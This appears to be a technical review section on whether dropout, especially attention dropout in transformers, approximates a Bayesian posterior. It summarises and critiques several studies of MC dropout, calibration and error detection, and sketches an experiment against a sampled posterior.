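In the sentence "Anna told Maria that she had won", the word "she" could refer to either person. Dividing the attention for "she" between the two names is a reasonable way to represent this ambiguity. The attention should stay divided however much text the model is trained on, so the division is not epistemic uncertainty about the parameters. A rare word does involve that kind of uncertainty, because the model may not have learned what to attend to until it has been trained on more examples of the word.

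The distributions over logits and attention weights in this section suit the first case. They are conditional on one trained network, and more data can narrow them only by changing that network. Where the network computes the width from the input, the objective doesn't require the width to be large for unfamiliar inputs. The network extrapolates the width, as it does softmax probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found better calibration on new kinds of text, which shows that such noise can be useful there, but the noise still isn't a posterior over parameters.

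Some accounts blur this distinction. *A Multi-target Bayesian Transformer Framework for Predicting Cardiovascular Disease Biomarkers during Pandemics* (2025) introduces variational inference with a posterior over model weights given the whole data set, then applies it to attention weights given one input and its output. The algebra is the same for both, but only the posterior over model weights describes what the model has learned from all its data.

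Heo and colleagues assigned epistemic uncertainty to the parameters and uncertainty in the data to the Gaussian logits. Dropout supplies $q$ for the parameters, with all the limitations of a fixed keep probability. Chen and Li's method falls between the two, because its global inducing points let the variance depend on how an input relates to what the network learned in training, even though the network's matrices are fixed.

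With random parameters $\omega$ and a local variable $z$, the variance of the network's output splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat y] = \mathbb E_\omega\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(\hat y \mid \omega)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb E_z[\hat y \mid \omega]\big),$$

and only the second term is epistemic. Suppose two equally likely settings of the parameters give average predictions of 0.70 and 0.78, and the local noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 under each. The local term is then 0.032 and the epistemic term 0.0016. Passes that draw both quantities afresh each time, as in Heo and colleagues' test, measure only the total. To separate the terms, one has to hold each draw of the parameters fixed while averaging over several draws of the attention.

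## What has been measured when dropout is left on in transformers?

Several groups have measured accuracy, calibration and error detection in transformers with dropout on at prediction time. Leaving it on throughout the network often makes errors easier to detect, though methods that need less computation can do as well. The main experiments vary or enable dropout in several places at once, so they don't isolate the effect of attention dropout. They also don't compare the predictions with those from an accurately sampled posterior. Most current large language models were probably trained without dropout.

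### Finding errors with dropout in different places

Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, fine-tuned ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with 37 dropout layers, on three small classification tasks. They then tested how well different uncertainty scores separated its wrong answers from its right ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The ordinary softmax probability scored about 79 on each task. With 20 passes at $p = 0.9$, the BALD score, which measures disagreement between passes, changed this as follows:

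| Dropout on at prediction time | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Last layer only | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |

The Bayesian reading is simplest for the last layer, where dropout masks the input to a trained matrix that the network uses once per sentence. Dropout in all layers includes attention-weight dropout and separate masks for each token, which the derivation doesn't cover. Yet last-layer dropout gave the worst error detection. This doesn't refute the derivation, because the network was trained with dropout everywhere, and switching most of it off samples only part of the fitted distribution. But it does show that dropout can produce a useful score outside the part of the network where the theory works best.

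Using dropout in all the layers took 65.5 seconds on the sentiment task instead of 3.1. Shelmanov and colleagues also tried selecting varied masks for the last layer. This took 3.3 seconds and raised the sentiment score by up to 3.2 points, but the masks no longer come from dropout's $q$.

In a later study, *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) switched on all the dropout layers together. They compared MC dropout with a score that needs only one pass through the model, the distance from a sentence's internal representation to the nearest class of training examples, adjusted for how the examples vary. They measured the errors that remain as the most uncertain predictions are rejected, so lower scores are better. On the paraphrase task, softmax scored 22.3, MC dropout 14.4 and the distance 13.4. On grammar,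 the scores were 49.5, 43.0 and 40.1. MC dropout did better than the distance at flagging sentences in which the model had mislabelled a name (15.8 against 17.3). Neither study tested attention dropout separately.

### Nineteen models and five settings

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, did vary attention dropout separately. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 4 million and 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The task was to judge whether an answer or continuation was correct. Half the examples came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and half from HellaSwag, which tests common-sense continuations of everyday scenes. There were 800 training examples and 200 test examples. After training, they ran each model 100 times under each of five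 settings. The average accuracies were:

| Attention keep probability | Feed-forward keep probability | SQuAD | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Raising attention dropout did slightly less damage than raising feed-forward dropout, but the keep probability at the other site was never above 0.9, so no run used attention dropout alone. Equal keep probabilities also don't mean equal amounts of noise in the output. In BERT's standard code, the feed-forward dropout setting also controls dropout on the embeddings and on the attention block's output. Sampling with a keep probability of 0.4, which the network never trained with, also draws from a different $q$ than the one training fitted.

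Caiado and Hahsler conclude that reasoning resists dropout much better than memory. But guessing would score 50% on their version of HellaSwag, and the models scored 50.8% with dropout off, so they had almost no above-chance accuracy to lose.

With both keep probabilities at 0.9, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. The largest drop in accuracy, from 73.5% to 49.7%, was in a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on SQuAD. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that specialised models are more fragile, but the second-largest drop, from 64.0% to 48.9%, was in ALBERT, a general-purpose model.

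These losses are for single masks, because Caiado and Hahsler scored each of the 100 passes separately and then averaged the accuracies. MC dropout instead averages the outputs of the passes before choosing an answer. If a model answered each question correctly in 70% of passes, its average accuracy would be 70%, but the majority answer over 100 passes would almost always be right. Averaging the outputs could therefore recover some of the loss, though it can't help on questions where most masks give the wrong answer.

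Their measure of stability, the standard deviation of accuracy between passes, also needs some interpretation. If $r_i$ is the proportion of passes that get question $i$ right, and each question has its own masks, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{200} r_i(1-r_i)},$$

which can't exceed 0.035. RoBERTa-base had a standard deviation of 0.034. This sounds small, but it means that the model was close to tossing a coin on every question. At the other extreme, GPT-Neo's standard deviation was 0.000, so hardly any of its 20,000 predictions changed. That is so few that one would want to check whether dropout was really active. ALBERT's accuracy, on the other hand, varied between passes even with dropout supposedly off. The study did not measure calibration.

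In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) compared dropout at different sites in a larger model. Their aim was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether the model's answer is right. A probe learns little from questions the model always answers correctly, so they used dropout to make the model worse, trained the probe on the impaired model and then applied it to the intact one. Dropout in the attention layers worked significantly better than dropout in later layers. But the final system uses no random masks, so we can't infer from this result how well attention dropout would sample a posterior.

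### Feeding the uncertainty back into attention

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use dropout to estimate how uncertain the model is about each token, and then change the attention accordingly. Their method works on a fine-tuned BERT classifier without retraining it. It makes ten passes, with keep probabilities of 0.9 for embeddings, 0.8 for attention and 0.7 for feed-forward layers. A token's uncertainty $U_j$ is the standard deviation of each entry of its embedding over the passes so far, averaged over the entries. The next pass multiplies each attention logit by a factor below 1:

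$$\tilde g_{ij} = g_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda u_{ij}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $u_{ij}$ is the uncertainty of the query token, the key token or both.

The stated aim is to reduce attention to unstable tokens, but the default version uses the query's uncertainty to multiply all of that query's logits by the same factor. This flattens the query's attention without singling out any key. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $U_i = 0.3$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.624, 0.264 and 0.112 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The version that uses the key's uncertainty can single out tokens, but it moves logits towards zero, so instability increases the attention given to a token with a negative logit. This version had the lowest calibration error of the variants on two of three tasks, but it sharply reduced accuracy on the third.

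The uncertainty estimate itself is also doubtful. Standard dropout replaces an embedding entry $x_{jk}$ with $x_{jk}/p$ or zero, so with enough passes

$$U_j = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\;\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}|x_{jk}|,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. At $p = 0.9$, this is one third of the average absolute size of the entries. It doesn't depend on how much the model has learned about the token. BERT also normalises its embeddings before this dropout, so $U_j$ should be similar for most tokens. Hossain and colleagues ran tests to check that the measure wasn't an artefact of embedding scale, but apart from sampling noise, scale is all that the formula contains.

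They measured calibration error on three tasks: whether a SQuAD 2.0 question is answerable, whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and sentiment (SST-2).

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 18.7% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| MC dropout with UAT-LITE's keep probabilities | 18.6% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 11.6% |
| UAT-LITE | 16.5% | 6.4% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
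| MC dropout throughout, 10 passes | 16.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 7.6% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

UAT-LITE's average error is 10% lower than BERT's, although the reduction given in the abstract is about 20%. Changing the attention seems to help at these keep probabilities, but plain MC dropout with ten passes was better on all three tasks. Temperature scaling, which divides the final scores by a single number fitted on validation data, was much better than either.

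UAT-LITE hardly changed how well confidence ranked the errors. The same remaining-error measure as before, here scaled between 0 and 1, went from 0.145 to 0.148 on MNLI and from 0.319 to 0.318 on SQuAD 2.0. Hossain and colleagues also tested the models on MNLI sentences from unfamiliar sources. BERT was more accurate on these than on sentences from familiar sources (74.6% against 71.6%) and better calibrated, so this was a weak test of behaviour on difficult new data.

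With ten passes, the method took 1,427 milliseconds per batch, nearly 23 times as long as ordinary BERT, which took 63. Hossain and colleagues recommend the method for offline use or for inputs already flagged as risky, and suggest combining it with temperature scaling.

They kept dropout on in the embeddings, attention and feed-forward layers together, so they didn't test attention dropout separately either. They attribute a 21% improvement in calibration to "attention-level" uncertainty in an ablation, but that term refers to the change in the logits, not to dropout on attention weights. They also split the prediction variance by layer for two example questions. Layers 9 to 11 each contributed about 12.5% for a question with no answer and 12.6% for one with an answer. They interpret the first figure as unresolved ambiguity and the second as confident reasoning, but the two figures are practically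 the same.

### What calibration can't establish

A user may care only about better calibration, which makes a model's probabilities more trustworthy, and better error detection, which helps to pick out the answers worth checking.

But neither can establish that $q$ is close to the posterior. Calibration depends on $q$ only through the average prediction for each input. If every draw from one $q$ gives a class a probability of 0.74, and draws from another give it 0.60 or 0.88 equally often, both average 0.74 and have the same calibration. Methods that use no distribution over the network's weights can also do well. Temperature scaling cut the average calibration error by two thirds, and in Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments on text classification, the distance score found errors as well as MC dropout did.

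A bad approximation can be better calibrated than the exact posterior if the model is wrong. Suppose the one-weight model assumes a noise variance of 1, but the real variance is 4. After 1,000 observations averaging 2, the exact posterior gives a predictive variance of about 1.0. Dropout with $p = 0.9$ gives 1.36, which is closer to 4 only because dropout greatly overstates the uncertainty about the weight.

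### A direct test against the posterior

A better test would use an attention model small enough that we could sample its posterior accurately. With one head, four-entry token vectors, two-entry queries and keys, and a single output, the query, key and value matrices contain only 20 numbers in total. We could draw the true parameters from the prior and use them to generate data with known noise, so that the model and prior are correct. We could then sample the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Foong and colleagues used as their reference for fully connected networks, starting from many points and checking that the runs agree.

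We would then train the same model with dropout at one site at a time: attention weights, attention logits, and the inputs to the query, key and value matrices. For the inputs, we would test both masks shared across tokens and separate masks for each token. The weight decay would have to match the prior at every data set size. We should compare predictions because many different parameter values compute the same function. For example, reversing the sign of every entry in both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ leaves all the logits unchanged.

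The amount of data has to vary, since a single size can be misleading. Take an even simpler case, in which each input is ten identical tokens with value 1 and the only unknown is the weight $w$ that multiplies their average. The prior is standard normal, the noise variance is 1 and the observations average 2. We can calculate the standard deviation of the predicted mean exactly, with attention-weight dropout at $p = 0.9$:

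| Observations | Exact posterior | Attention-weight dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

An experiment with 24 observations would find that dropout's spread is almost exactly right. With ten observations the spread is too small, and with 1,000 it is nearly seven times too large.

For the full model, one could choose the keep probability at one data set size and keep it fixed at the others, then repeat the experiment with learned keep probabilities. The test inputs should include longer sequences, repeated tokens and gaps in the training data. The experiment should also compare how predictions for different inputs vary together, since the right spread at each input doesn't guarantee the right joint distribution. If one site matched the posterior on all of these, that would be evidence that its masks approximate the posterior, at least in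 small models. A large network could still behave differently, because training may not find an equally good solution.

### Models trained without dropout

In recent work, researchers mostly advise against dropout when a language model trains on its data only once. Liu and colleagues got better pretraining results without dropout, but they applied it to the attention and feed-forward blocks together, so they didn't test the two separately either. Higher dropout rates did more harm. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which had helped in earlier work on other networks, was also worse than not using it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also reports that both a transformer and an older recurrent design did considerably better without dropout.

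*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) uses dropout during reinforcement learning to produce varied attempts at a problem, and turns it off when the model is deployed. The paper describes dropout as "a mechanism the field has largely retired for regularization" and notes that much of the code for current language models has few places to switch it on.

It is reasonable to assume that a large language model had no dropout in pretraining unless its developers report otherwise. Models trained several times on the same data may be exceptions. High-quality text is becoming scarce, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that such repetition has become common. The paper proposes dropping tokens rather than units as a regulariser. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the remedies for overfitting on repeated data. This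 evidence comes from open models and published research, so it doesn't establish how every company trains its models.

The central step of the variational argument fails for such a model, because training didn't minimise the dropout loss that matches the ELBO. Adding masks afterwards defines a $q$ around the trained weights, but training didn't fit that $q$ to the posterior.

When dropout is turned on only after training, the spread of the predictions partly depends on details of the solution that did not matter during training. For example, if a network's output is the sum of two weights, the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, -8)$ both predict 2. If we keep each weight independently with probability $p = 0.9$ and divide the kept weights by $p$, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.47 in the first case and 4.27 in the second. Dropout training would have strongly discouraged the second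 solution, because random masking adds 18.2 to its expected squared error. Training without dropout distinguishes the two only through weight decay, if there is any.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, likewise rule out the dropout approach for the many popular language models that don't include dropout. They instead add small random numbers to the feed-forward activations. With ten sampled answers per question on a set of school mathematics problems, this improved error detection in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 71.6 to 76.1, on a scale where 50 is chance, without reducing accuracy. They call the noise a surrogate for the posterior, but the user chooses its size, so the improvement is evidence only that sensitivity to noise helps reveal errors.

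*Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) studied adding dropout to regression networks trained without it, and found that the method works only if one also rescales the resulting uncertainty. Rescaling can make the error bars useful, but their size then depends as much on the rescaling as on the dropout masks.

### Adding uncertainty during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also use random weights. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds them to LoRA, a method that adds the product of two small trained matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Each entry of the first small matrix is drawn from a Gaussian with a trained mean $\theta$ and variance $\alpha(x)\theta^2$, where a small network computes $\alpha$ from the input $x$. The noise is present throughout fine-tuning, so the network learns to work with it. At prediction time, one can use the means, which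 takes no extra computation, or sample several times to estimate uncertainty.

BaLoRA averaged 84.7% accuracy on eight common-sense tasks with Llama 3 8B, compared with 80.8% for ordinary LoRA with the same settings. The main evidence about uncertainty comes from predicting the band gap, an electronic property, of porous materials called metal–organic frameworks. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.346 for BaLoRA and 0.309 for an ensemble of ordinary LoRA models, which needs several fine-tuning runs. Coscia and colleagues acknowledge that both correlations are only moderate. In image classification, BaLoRA had the lowest calibration error on two of four data sets and the second lowest on the other two, but all the differences were small.

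BaLoRA is trained with an ELBO, but its $q$ changes with the input $x$, so it doesn't approximate an ordinary posterior over the added weights, which would depend on the fine-tuning data and stay the same for every new input. The prior also depends on the trained values. Its variance is $\frac{1-p}{p}\theta^2$, which makes the KL term the same for every $\theta$, much as in Kharitonov and colleagues' version of Gaussian dropout. That term favours $\alpha = (1-p)/p$, so at $p = 0.9$ it pulls the relative spread of every weight towards one third, the same as ordinary dropout. (The printed KL formula has a plus sign where the algebra gives a minus, which changes the preferred $\alpha$ from 0.111 to 0.091.) BaLoRA is a practical way to get uncertainty scores from a fine-tuned model that never used dropout in pretraining, but it would need the same comparison with a sampled posterior before its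 spread could be read as the uncertainty about the weights that remains given the data.
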